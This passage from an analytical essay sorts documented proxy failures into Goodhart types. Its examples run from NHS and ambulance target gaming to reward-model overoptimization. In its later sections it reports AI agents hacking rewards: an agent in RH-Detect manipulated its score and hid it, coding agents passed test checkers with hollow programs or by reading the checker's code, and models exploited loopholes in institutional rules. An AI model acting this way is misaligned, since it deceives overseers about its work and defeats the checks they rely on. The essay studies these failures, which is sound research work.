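A *composite* measure settles that question by giving each part an explicit weight and adding up the weighted scores. But the weights can be wrong. Suppose the employment agency gives one point for an interview and five more if the applicant gets a job. If finding someone a job takes as long as eight quick interviews, the interviews earn eight points and the job earns only six. Ridgway also described a composite measure in the Air Force that lowered morale and set crews against each other.

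### Smith's eight consequences

The economist Peter Smith made a more detailed list in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), describing eight consequences with examples from British public services. *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001) defined them again for the National Health Service (NHS). The examples below are from Goddard and Smith, except the benefit offices, which are from the 1995 article.

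- *Tunnel vision* means concentrating on what the scheme measures and neglecting other important things. NHS managers were preoccupied with waiting lists for years, and less measurable parts of care may have suffered.
- *Suboptimization* means pursuing local objectives at the expense of the whole organization. Managers of benefit offices resisted new technology because introducing it threatened their targets for settling claims quickly.
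- *Myopia* means concentrating on the short term. A drug that helps people stop smoking uses up a doctor's budget this year, but may save money later.
- *Measure fixation* means pursuing success as measured, not as intended. When hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within five minutes, some employed a "hello nurse" who merely made contact with each patient in that time.
- *Misrepresentation* means manipulating data, by anything from creative accounting to fraud. For example, a hospital might lose its worst patient satisfaction reports.
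- *Misinterpretation* means drawing the wrong conclusion because many things affect a measure. A hospital with sicker patients may have a higher death rate without giving worse care.
- *Gaming* means changing one's behaviour for strategic advantage. Doctors who expect a target for prescribing generic drugs may prescribe few of them in the year that sets the baseline.
- *Ossification* means paralysis caused by a rigid system of measurement. A gynaecology department judged by its share of day-case surgery may be slow to adopt techniques that let it treat the same patients as outpatients.

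In 2001 Goddard and Smith added *complacency*. Some hospital managers said they could probably do better but were happy to stay in the middle of the rankings and avoid attention.

Smith attributed both misinterpretation and gaming to the regulator's limited ability to process performance data. A regulator who knew how many generic drugs a doctor could reasonably prescribe would not need to infer it from last year's figure, and the doctor would gain nothing by prescribing fewer.

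### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how tunnel vision can arise even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test results. Tests can measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking.

In their model, people don't mind working up to a certain point, and they care only about the total amount of work, not how they divide it. Suppose a teacher is comfortable working eight hours a day, and a day of *t* hours lowers the teacher's well-being by (*t* − 8)²/2. The teacher spends *b* hours on basic skills and *w* hours on creative work, and the value to the pupils is *b* × *w*, so neither is worth anything without the other.

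On a fixed salary, the teacher works eight hours and is willing to divide them as the school asks. Four hours each of basic skills and creative work give a value of 16. Now suppose the school adds a bonus, based on test results, that works out at 2 for each hour spent on basic skills. The teacher drops creative work, which earns no bonus, and adds hours of basic skills until the burden of another hour equals the bonus, which happens when *t* − 8 = 2. The teacher then spends ten hours on basic skills and none on creative work, so test results would look excellent but the value is zero. Even a tiny bonus would make the teacher drop creative work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this.

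This result assumes that the teacher is indifferent between tasks and that the unmeasured task is essential. A more general version of their model gives less extreme answers. Suppose an hour of basic skills is worth 1 to the school, an hour of creative work is worth 2, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces *k* hours of creative work. The net gain from an extra hour of basic skills is then 1 − 2*k*, which is also the best bonus per hour if the test is accurate. The best bonus is one half if *k* is one quarter, and zero if *k* is one half. If *k* is larger, the school should in theory penalize good results. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than 1. Noise in the test brings the best bonus closer to zero if the teacher dislikes risk.

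The test results in this model do measure basic skills. The failure occurs because the measured and unmeasured parts of the goal compete for the teacher's time, just as happiness and beauty competed for a limited budget in Neth's example.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares English health targets with Soviet factory production targets. From 2001 the government published star ratings of NHS organizations, based on a few key targets and a wider set of indicators. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" and check it for three problems that were common in the Soviet Union.

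In a *ratchet effect*, the regulator bases next year's target on this year's performance, so managers avoid doing too well. Suppose a clinic can treat 130 patients in a good year and 110 in a bad one. If it treats 130 and that becomes the new target, it will miss the target in the next bad year. Treating 110 every year is safer for the manager, but it leaves 20 people untreated in every good year. Goddard and Smith's doctors do the same with generic drugs.

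In a *threshold effect*, a fixed target gives poor performers a reason to improve but lets good performers slip back towards it. The target can also rank performers badly. Suppose one ambulance crew reaches every patient in 7 minutes 50 seconds, while another reaches 70% of patients in 4 minutes and the rest in 9. The second crew is much faster on average, at 5.5 minutes. But if the target is to reach 75% of patients within 8 minutes, the first crew passes with 100% and the second fails with 70%.

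Reducing one of these effects tends to worsen the other. Basing each organization's target on its own past performance reduces threshold effects but strengthens the ratchet effect, while setting a single target for everyone does the opposite.

*Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of performance that the target leaves out. One major hospital met its waiting time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood also use the term for altered records, so it covers several items that Smith lists separately.

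They divide the people and organizations subject to targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures, but don't manipulate data either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the regulator's goals but game the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" don't share those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Their example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

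Reactive gamers fit awkwardly into adversarial Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant define as involving an agent with different goals. A hospital manager may care as much about patients as the health minister does and still falsify a waiting time to keep their job. Bevan and Hood also worry that people change type, as when honest triers see gamers rewarded and learn to game too.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

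English ambulance services had to reach 75% of patients with possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only three services met this target in 2000–01, shortly before star ratings covered them. In 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales had the same target but no star ratings. Its ambulance service missed the target, then the easier targets of 65% and 60% that the government set in its place.

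Some of the improvement in English response times was false, but much of it was probably real. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In some services it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply afterwards. Inspectors found that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. They estimated that these corrections had improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

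The inspectors had to look at the whole pattern of times to identify gaming. One service had a spike at eight minutes, but also at all the other whole minutes, because staff often rounded the times they entered by hand.

A service could also raise its score by changing which calls counted. Suppose 30 of its calls are in the most urgent category and it reaches 18 of them in time, a rate of 60%. If it moves eight of the late calls to a less urgent category, its rate rises to 18 out of 22, or 82%, even though its response times haven't changed. The share of emergency calls in the top category ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. Staff at many services alleged that calls were reclassified in this way, but inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

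Even real improvements in response times had drawbacks. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients within eight minutes. Urgent requests from family doctors did not count towards the target, so they could get lower priority. Bevan and Hood point out that when reported figures meet a target, a government often can't tell whether all is well, unmeasured services have suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has falsified the data.

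### Measures that wear out

Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, take a longer view. The *performance paradox* is a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself, caused by indicators losing their value over time. Van Thiel and Leeuw take four explanations from earlier work by Meyer and Gupta:

- *Positive learning*: everyone improves until the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad ones.
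- *Perverse learning*: people discover what the indicator covers and use that knowledge to manipulate it.
- *Selection*: better performers replace the poor ones, so those who remain are much alike.
- *Suppression*: people ignore differences in performance.

Waiting lists are an example of perverse learning. The NHS agreed that nobody should wait more than two years for an operation, but it measured the wait from the first hospital consultation. Hospitals postponed consultations, which shortened the recorded wait without getting patients their operations any sooner.

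Positive learning and selection can make scores less informative while performance on the goal improves, as in the school where every pupil earned the top mark. These are Goodhart failures only in the sense that the correlation has weakened.

The paradox can also make performance look worse than it is. Dutch police were solving a shrinking share of crimes, although they were arresting more offenders and more of those offenders were being sentenced. One reason was that the police were catching more groups who committed crimes together. Arresting one burglar who broke into ten houses solves ten crimes, but arresting ten vandals who wrecked one bus shelter solves only one. The indicator became misleading because patterns of crime changed. Nobody had to optimize it, so this is not a Goodhart failure as defined in the first section.

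Van Thiel and Leeuw distinguish unintended paradoxes from deliberate ones, but say that a deliberate one can occur only where the conditions for an unintended one already exist. A job centre, for example, may have a duty to help the people who most need it but be scored on how many people it places in work. This rewards the centre for favouring clients who would find jobs easily, whether or not anyone set out to exploit the score.

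### Smith's list and the four Goodhart types

The table below lists the mechanism and the actor separately because "adversarial" describes who acts rather than how a proxy fails. The assignments reflect one reasonable reading, and some depend on the details of the case.

| Smith's consequence | Closest mechanism | Who acts | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Causal | Agent | Good |
| Suboptimization | Causal | Agent | Partial |
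| Myopia | Causal | Agent | Good |
| Measure fixation | Causal | Agent | Good |
| Misrepresentation | Causal (metric manipulation) | Agent | Good |
| Misinterpretation | Regressional, if the regulator selects on the data | Regulator | Partial |
| Gaming | Causal | Agent | Partial |
| Ossification | Unclear | Agent | Poor |

Most of Smith's eight failures fall into one cell of the grid in the earlier section on exclusivity, the cell where another agent intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant would call these failures adversarial, but Smith separates a hospital that hires a "hello nurse" from one that loses its patient surveys. Smith has no separate item for agents who only select, such as a job centre that chooses easy clients, and none of the eight is clearly extremal.

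Four items don't map cleanly:

- *Suboptimization* can occur when every local measure is accurate. A benefit office that settles claims quickly really is doing what its target asks. The problem is that its objective conflicts with another part of the organization's plans, which resembles Manheim's coordination failures.
- *Misinterpretation* doesn't require optimization. A minister who reads a table of hospital death rates and blames the wrong hospital has made a mistake, but has not put any pressure on the measure. If the minister closes the hospitals with the highest rates, some of them will have had bad luck or sicker patients, and the failure is at least partly regressional.
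- *Gaming* in Smith's sense lowers the proxy. When doctors hold back on generic drugs, the measured figure and the real amount of generic prescribing fall together, so the link between them is intact. The link that breaks is the one between last year's prescribing and what the doctors are capable of, which the regulator used to set the target.
- *Ossification* begins with a change outside the scheme. Day-case surgery may have been a good sign of modern gynaecology until outpatient techniques appeared. This resembles a change in regime, but new technology caused the change, not selection for extreme values. The target then does harm by discouraging the department from adopting the new technique.

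### How common is each failure?

Later lists are longer. *Games People Play*, a 2020 commentary on gaming in health care, mentions Mannion and Braithwaite's list of 20 hazards. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) lists 48 unintended consequences, including some good ones, such as pride in high performance. It draws on a review of 41 papers and interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario.

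Li and Evans cite 17 sources for tunnel vision, 16 for gaming, 13 for misrepresentation and 12 for measure fixation. They cite six each for myopia and ossification (which they call fossilization), four for suboptimization and three for misinterpretation. Their definition of gaming is broader than Smith's and includes choosing patients who will improve the figures. The citation counts show how often researchers write about each failure, which may differ from how often it happens.

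The people in Ontario had different complaints, most often about paperwork, low morale, measures that ignored local circumstances, and conflicting demands from different authorities. Paperwork and low morale are costs of running a measurement scheme, and can occur even if the measure tracks its goal perfectly. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe an earlier survey by Fitz-Gibbon, in which 104 British head teachers answered open-ended questions about performance data. Their comments touched on every item on Smith's list except ossification.

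A few studies cited by Bevan and Hood tried to measure gaming directly, and found it in 7% to 33% of organizations. The 7% comes from spot checks that found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 NHS organizations, and the 33% comes from the ambulance services. Nobody audited the data systematically, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the NHS as a whole.

*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined records from four hospitals between 2007 and 2012. From 2009, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. If staff recorded times accurately, about one in ten of the stays listed as 360 to 369 minutes would be exactly 360 minutes, the six-hour limit. At one hospital this share reached 24%, which suggests that staff were recording some late departures as just on time.

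The researchers also looked for a spike in the 15 minutes before the deadline. They took the percentage of admitted patients who left the department in that period and subtracted the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. In 2009 only one hospital had a spike, and it was small. By 2012 the difference was about 4 percentage points at three hospitals and over 8 at the fourth. A spike is weaker evidence than the rounded times, because staff may really have hurried to finish before the deadline.

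Gaming increased after hospitals had made the real improvements. *New Zealand's emergency department target* compares the reported length of stay at four hospitals with the total, which includes time in short-stay units where hospitals keep patients for observation. Both fell between 2008 and 2010, but only the reported stay continued to fall in 2011 and 2012, because hospitals were increasingly meeting the target by moving patients into these units. An evaluation after the first year or two would have found the target largely successful.

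There is also evidence against widespread harm. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* describes an analysis of English hospitals between 2002 and 2007 that found no dysfunctional effects of the emergency target, and possibly some benefit to the quality of care. But the analysis covered only deaths and hospital admissions. It could also have missed gaming altogether if hospitals used different tactics, because the effect of each tactic might have been too small to show up in national figures.

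## What happens when documented cases are sorted into the four types?

The hospital studies counted cases of gaming but didn't try to separate the effects of noise, extreme values and interventions. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first quantitative attempt to do that, using language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Other writers have relied on judgement, and some have changed the definitions of the types. Cases that are examined closely usually mix several types, and the published evidence seldom shows how much each one contributed.

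### An experiment that measures the goal

To see how far a proxy departs from its goal, researchers have to measure both. Measuring the goal is expensive when it is human approval, because people have to compare thousands of answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the goal. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

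They then optimized for each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they had a language model write *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by a distance, *d*, between the optimized answers and the original model's answers. The square of *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* grows very slowly as *n* increases.

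The gold score, which starts at zero, followed a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: G = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: G = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of six answers gives a gold score of about 0.8. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers and only then tested it on up to 60,000, so it successfully predicted results outside the data used to choose it.

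### Which part of the curve is which type?

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to *d*. Suppose it rises by 1.5 for each unit of *d*, with α and β as before. At *d* = 2, the proxy score is 3 and the gold score is 1.2, because the α term adds 2 and the β term subtracts 0.8. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy score of 3 and the α term of 2 as regressional Goodhart, and attribute the further loss of 0.8 mainly to extremal Goodhart. The regressional formula gives a ratio of 2 to 3 if the noise has half the variance of the goal.

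Gao and colleagues argue for a second mechanism because regressional error alone would produce a curve that never turns down, at least if the goal is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow enough range. The gold scores did turn down, so either the noise had some other distribution or another type of failure was present. They expected another type of failure, because optimization produces answers less and less like the ones the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness to unfamiliar answers.

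Heavy-tailed noise is a serious alternative explanation, since it made the quality of the radio station's songs peak and then fall. However, Kwa and colleagues found that reward model scores mostly have light tails, which counts against it. Best-of-n sampling allows a more direct test. Selection with independent noise can't do worse than a random choice, which scores zero here, so a measured gold score below zero would rule out independent noise, but a downturn alone would not. The fitted formula drops below zero once *d* exceeds α/β, twice the distance at which it peaks. With the constants above, reaching that distance would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so the test is practical only for much worse proxies.

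The α term may not be purely regressional either, since causal failures would look similar in these experiments. The slope is only approximate, because a straight line didn't fit the proxy scores very well. Comparing the two methods might help separate regressional from causal failures, because best-of-n only selects among answers the original model could write, while reinforcement learning intervenes on the model. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. If intervention had simply added causal failures, one would expect reinforcement learning to do worse throughout. The comparison isn't clean, though, since reinforcement learning may largely make the model favour answers it could already write.

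The experiment also can't detect flaws that the gold model shares with the proxies. If both overrate long answers, those answers count as good in the results.

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as optimization that favours high-reward outputs while degrading the true objective. By that definition, hacking starts only after the gold score peaks, even though the proxy overstates the goal from the beginning.

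### Are models still too weak for adversarial failures?

Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak for adversarial failures, and they found no evidence to the contrary. When they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same. They warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

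Models are no longer too weak. The agent in RH-Detect's word-game example manipulated its score and hid that it had done so. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that models can also learn to exploit the rules of simulated institutions. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed amendments that had closed loopholes, and rewarded a model for doing well under the older versions. The prompts didn't ask the model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed.

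In one simulation, the model had to get an airline passenger to a destination cheaply. Its plan included "hidden-city" tickets, where the passenger books a longer journey and gets off at the stopover. It advised the passenger to take only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and to keep frequent-flyer accounts off the booking.

Training explains only a small part of this. Before training, the same model already exploited 54% of the loopholes when given the same number of attempts. The model also worked from a written scoring rule, in a simulation that simplifies how institutions respond. The study is stronger evidence that models *can* find such strategies than of how often they would use them elsewhere.

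Gao and colleagues' formulas may still hold for stronger models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes agents that neglect whatever an evaluation leaves out from agents that put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, but it offers only conjectures about the second group. Repeating the gold-model experiment with a current model could show whether making work harder to evaluate changes the curves.

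### Sorting the hacks of coding agents

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the four types to records of AI agents carrying out command-line tasks. The records come from a benchmark called Terminal-Wrench, which has 11 categories of exploit. Belenky and colleagues place four of them:

- *Hollow implementation*, where the agent satisfies the checking program without doing the real work, is extremal. This category has 2,243 records.
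- *Output spoofing* is also extremal.
- *Structural extraction*, where the agent reads the checker's code to find the expected output, is adversarial.
- *Constraint loophole*, where the agent follows the letter of the task but not its intent, is causal.

They place no category under regressional Goodhart. They did not test these assignments, and they leave labelling each record by type to future work. All 2,243 hollow implementations count as extremal only because their whole category was assigned to that type. Researchers had prompted the agents to hack, so the records are weak evidence of how often each type would occur without prompting.

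Belenky and colleagues define the four types differently from Manheim and Garrabrant. They call a failure regressional if the correlation between proxy and goal weakens under optimization, which is close to the general definition of a Goodhart failure. They call it extremal if optimizing past some threshold makes the outcome actively worse, which is about severity. A single hollow program can meet all four definitions, because passing the checker no longer indicates a working program, the user is worse off than with an honest failure, the agent has raised the result without doing the work that normally raises it, and the agent has exploited a gap in the checker.

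A hollow implementation is clearly causal by the 2018 definitions, because the agent passes the check without solving the task. The extremal label fits less well. A pass/fail checker gives a real solution the same score as a hollow one, so the passing score isn't extreme. One could reply that the *program* is extreme because it is unlike anything the checker's author had in mind. The same dispute arises over the boat race.

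### Cases without labels, and a label that kept changing

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, summarize the four types, then describe a series of real cases without assigning them to types. They organize the cases by other themes, such as gaming and short-term thinking. The table gives possible assignments for four of the cases.

| Case | Possible mechanism | Who acts |
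|---|---|---|
| A model for predicting strokes picked out people who used a lot of health care | Regressional, if a hospital selects patients by its predictions | Hospital |
| Essay-marking software gave high marks to computer-generated nonsense full of sophisticated words | Extremal or causal | Whoever submits the essay |
| YouTube treated viewing time as a sign of happy viewers, which rewarded conspiracy videos | Causal | YouTube, video makers or both |
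| American teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores | Causal | School staff |

The stroke model is not a Goodhart failure until someone acts on it. The researchers had no direct data on who had strokes, only on who had gone to a doctor and been diagnosed, so the proxy was poor before anyone optimized it. Sorting the YouTube case requires knowing whether the company's recommendations spread existing conspiracy videos or led people to make more of them.

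Judgements about which type a case belongs to can be unstable. The LessWrong post *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* treats agreement as a proxy for good reasoning and communication, and looks for ways each type could spoil it. Some of these failures are easy to classify. The people who agree with you most may just share your background, which is regressional, or they may be flatterers, which is adversarial. Power also makes people agree with you, but the post classifies it as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and the final answer is still tentative.

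Each of these answers fits a different version of the case, and the author was trying to give all three versions one label. The failure is regressional if a manager picks advisers by how much they agree, and the manager's rank makes some of them agree more, at random. It is causal if the manager seeks promotion because it seems to produce agreement. It is adversarial if staff pretend to agree to win favour.

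One commenter on the post treated a failure as regressional if the signal stops working as soon as someone optimizes it, and as extremal if it works for a while first. The commenter's regressional example was an empty inbox, which normally shows that you have dealt with your email, but not if you set up a filter to delete it all. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that metric manipulation, a causal failure. This disagreement is about definitions, so no further facts about the inbox could settle it. The post's author still found the exercise useful, especially for the causal type, which produced a long list of examples that fell into three groups.

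The next four cases are detailed enough to examine closely. Assigning them to types here is an exercise, not a published finding, and each assignment depends on evidence that someone could collect.

### Answer length in reward models

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. They also report that optimized models in other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

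Suppose that in a model's ordinary answers, quality rises by half a point per 100 words up to 400 words and then stops rising. The reward model has learned to add half a point per 100 words at any length. Training then lengthens the average answer from 200 to 600 words, which raises the reward by 2 points. If the new words are as informative as those in ordinary answers of the same length, quality rises by 1 point, and the 1-point gap between the two increases is an extremal failure. If the new words are pure padding, quality doesn't rise, and the gap is 2 points. At least 1 of those points is a causal failure. Either type alone would explain the other point, since padding adds no quality at any length and even good answers stop improving at 400 words.

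Several experiments could separate these mechanisms. Researchers could add empty sentences to existing answers and see whether the reward rises, which would show that the causal mechanism can operate. They could ask people to rate ordinary answers of many lengths to find the length at which quality stops improving. They could also have the reward model choose among the original model's answers of equal length. Length could not explain any remaining shortfall in quality.

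None of this would show whether the padding is adversarial. To test that, one could tell the model that a different judge who dislikes long answers will score its work. A model that pads out of habit should keep padding, while one that deliberately exploits the reward should stop. But a model might also write less because it follows instructions well, so the result would be suggestive at best.

### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

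Even an honest coding agent can produce programs that pass the tests but don't work. Suppose it solves 10 of 100 hard tasks, and the tests wrongly pass 5% of bad programs. On average, 4.5 of the 90 bad programs pass, so about 31% of passing programs are wrong. This resembles a regressional failure, because a developer who selects programs by their test results also selects for luck. A second set of tests with independent blind spots would catch most of these programs.

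New tests would catch both programs that passed by luck and programs with special answers for the visible tests, so failing them doesn't separate luck from cheating. It's better to give the agent similar tasks without letting it see the tests. If, for example, 60% of its passing programs are wrong when it can see the tests and 31% are wrong when it can't, the difference is probably causal. Inspecting the programs would help confirm this, since a lucky program is unlikely to contain a list of the expected answers.

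In an extremal failure, a test suite would work well on ordinary programs but poorly on very unusual ones. To check for this, researchers could measure how often the tests wrongly pass unusual programs written by people who couldn't see the tests. If the rate is still 5%, unusual programs alone do not explain the failure.

The failure is also adversarial if the agent's goals differ from the developer's. Merely taking a shortcut is much weaker evidence of such a difference than hiding it, or taking it after the developer has explicitly ruled it out. The exploits in Terminal-Wrench are even weaker evidence, because the researchers had asked for them.

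### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

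Picking the highest of many noisy scores is a regressional failure. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the difference was within the normal margin of error, but choosing the best score takes advantage of that error. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

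Arena estimates the effect at only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes come in. These figures are compatible, because more votes make each score less noisy. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently: about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 from testing 20 in another.

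The larger gains depend on real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note responding to the simulation, argues that these differences are not a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model. In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, two versions of one model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Choosing the better-liked version is a success if the goal is to please Arena's voters, but if the goal is general usefulness, the choice may favour a version that is better only at pleasing voters.

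Meta's entry seems to have done some of this. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customized for human preference. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the entry fell from second to fifth place when the ranking corrected for features such as length and formatting. This suggests a causal failure, and also an adversarial one, since Meta had its own reasons to want a high rank. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the unmodified version came 32nd. But the second-place score may have been accurate for the customized version, in which case part of the problem was that readers took the score to describe a different model.

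Companies can also train on the prompts they collect from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data coming from Arena. On a test made of Arena prompts, the three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a rival model. On a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena objects that the first test uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, not real votes. Singh and colleagues point out that the test's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that training a model to do better on the test will also win it more votes. Assuming that it will is the mistake that the causal type describes.

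New votes on the chosen version would show the regressional part, because any drop from its private score would be due to luck. Comparing the versions on tasks unlike Arena's would show how much of the remaining advantage is general. Both tests require companies to disclose the scores of their unpublished versions, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

### Unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo

Thomas and Uminsky describe how the American bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the sale of additional products to existing customers. Under intense pressure to raise the figures, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent.

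Opening these accounts was a causal failure by metric manipulation, because it raised the number of products without improving anyone's relationship with the bank. It was also a cobra effect, because the pressure to sell gave employees the motive to open them. The case resembles the ambulance services' "corrected" response times, except that the employees created real accounts instead of only altering records.

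The sales that customers did agree to are harder to classify. Suppose a branch raises its average from three accounts per customer to five, all of them authorized, and customers become no more loyal. If customers who chose five accounts without pressure are also no more loyal than those with three, loyalty stops rising with the number of accounts after three, and the failure is extremal. If they are more loyal, the failure is causal, because sales pressure can produce the accounts but not the loyalty that usually goes with them. The bank could check by comparing customers who have three accounts with those who have five at branches where employees were under little pressure to sell.

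There could also be a regressional failure. If managers promoted the employees with the highest sales, some would have sold more because their branches were in wealthy neighbourhoods. Moving employees between branches would help to show how much of each person's record was due to location.

It is also unclear who counts as the regulator. If senior managers wanted lasting relationships and didn't know about the false accounts, they were the regulator and the employees were the agents. If they knew and wanted impressive figures for investors, the investors were the regulator and the managers were agents too. Sales data can't show which is true, but internal documents showing what the managers knew might.

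## Which failures fit none of the four types?

Most of the cases in the previous section fitted more than one type. Other failures seem to fit none.

Garrabrant left room for more types by writing "(at least) four", a phrase he repeated in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), his announcement of the paper with Manheim on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Manheim was bolder in his later work on groups of agents, where he mentioned "the completeness of the above categorization". That categorization covers single agents and lists regressional failures, the two kinds of extremal failure, and causal failures. He did not argue there that it was complete.

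Manheim also called his list of five multi-agent failures "conceptually complete", but named three limits. First, the list deals mainly with two parties, or with agents who are harmless individually, so it leaves out indirect manipulation and groups that manipulate a system together. Second, it leaves out factors that make a failing measure worse. Third, it leaves out failures that don't directly involve over-optimizing a measure, such as a system that learns a bias from its training data. The first limit is the hardest to reconcile with a claim of completeness, because Manheim accepts that larger groups of agents may produce more specific classes of failure.

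A failure shows that the four types are incomplete only if someone was optimizing a proxy, the optimization weakened the proxy's relationship to the goal, and no existing subtype explains why. If nobody was optimizing a proxy, or the relationship did not weaken, the failure is outside the definition of a Goodhart failure. Such a failure may still be a reason to change the definition.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look for a single mechanism behind failing proxies in biology, economics and AI. In their reply to commentaries on the article, they make a similar distinction. Only *closed* proxy failures, in which optimization makes the proxy worse, are Goodhart failures. In an *open* failure, the proxy is poor for some other reason. For example, a university might judge its academics' contribution to society by their public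 appearances, which may never have been a good guide. Relying more on the proxy can help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

### Measures that help to produce their own evidence

Manheim takes his example of a factor that makes failures worse from Cathy O'Neil, a critic of the use of algorithms in public life. A system predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents, so the police patrol those areas more and find more crime there. The new records become the system's training data and seem to confirm its prediction.

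Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each patrol records two of the crimes in its district without deterring any. The police have always sent six patrols to the first district and four to the second, so they record 12 crimes in the first and 8 in the second. A system trained on these records predicts 12 and 8. If the police then divide their patrols in proportion to this forecast, they record 12 and 8 again. The forecast matches the records exactly every month, although the two districts have the same amount of crime.

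This is an open failure, because the records were just as misleading before anyone used the system. But suppose the police react more strongly by sending eight patrols to the district with the higher forecast and two to the other. They record 16 crimes in the first district and 4 in the second. The records have become less accurate because of how the police used them, so this is a Goodhart failure. It is a causal one, since extra patrols raise recorded crime without changing actual crime.

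Manheim thinks this kind of feedback is especially likely in systems that train by playing against themselves. In those systems, he also describes it as a case of model insufficiency, which connects it to an existing type.

None of the four types captures the fact that failures of self-validating measures are hard to detect. A regulator can usually discover a bad proxy by comparing its predictions with what happens, but a self-validating measure looks excellent in that comparison. This is the best reason to treat such measures as a separate type.

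However, self-validation can also occur with other mechanisms. When an employer hires the applicants with the highest test scores, some will usually disappoint because luck raised their scores, which is a regressional failure. If managers know the scores and rate high scorers generously, the ratings may hide this failure from the employer. Self-validation therefore describes how the regulator checks a proxy, just as "adversarial" describes who acts. The deception category in RH-Detect, the 2026 collection of reward-hacking datasets, is similar, because an agent can hide many kinds of exploit. A classification could record concealment separately without adding a fifth mechanism.

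### Optimization that changes what people want

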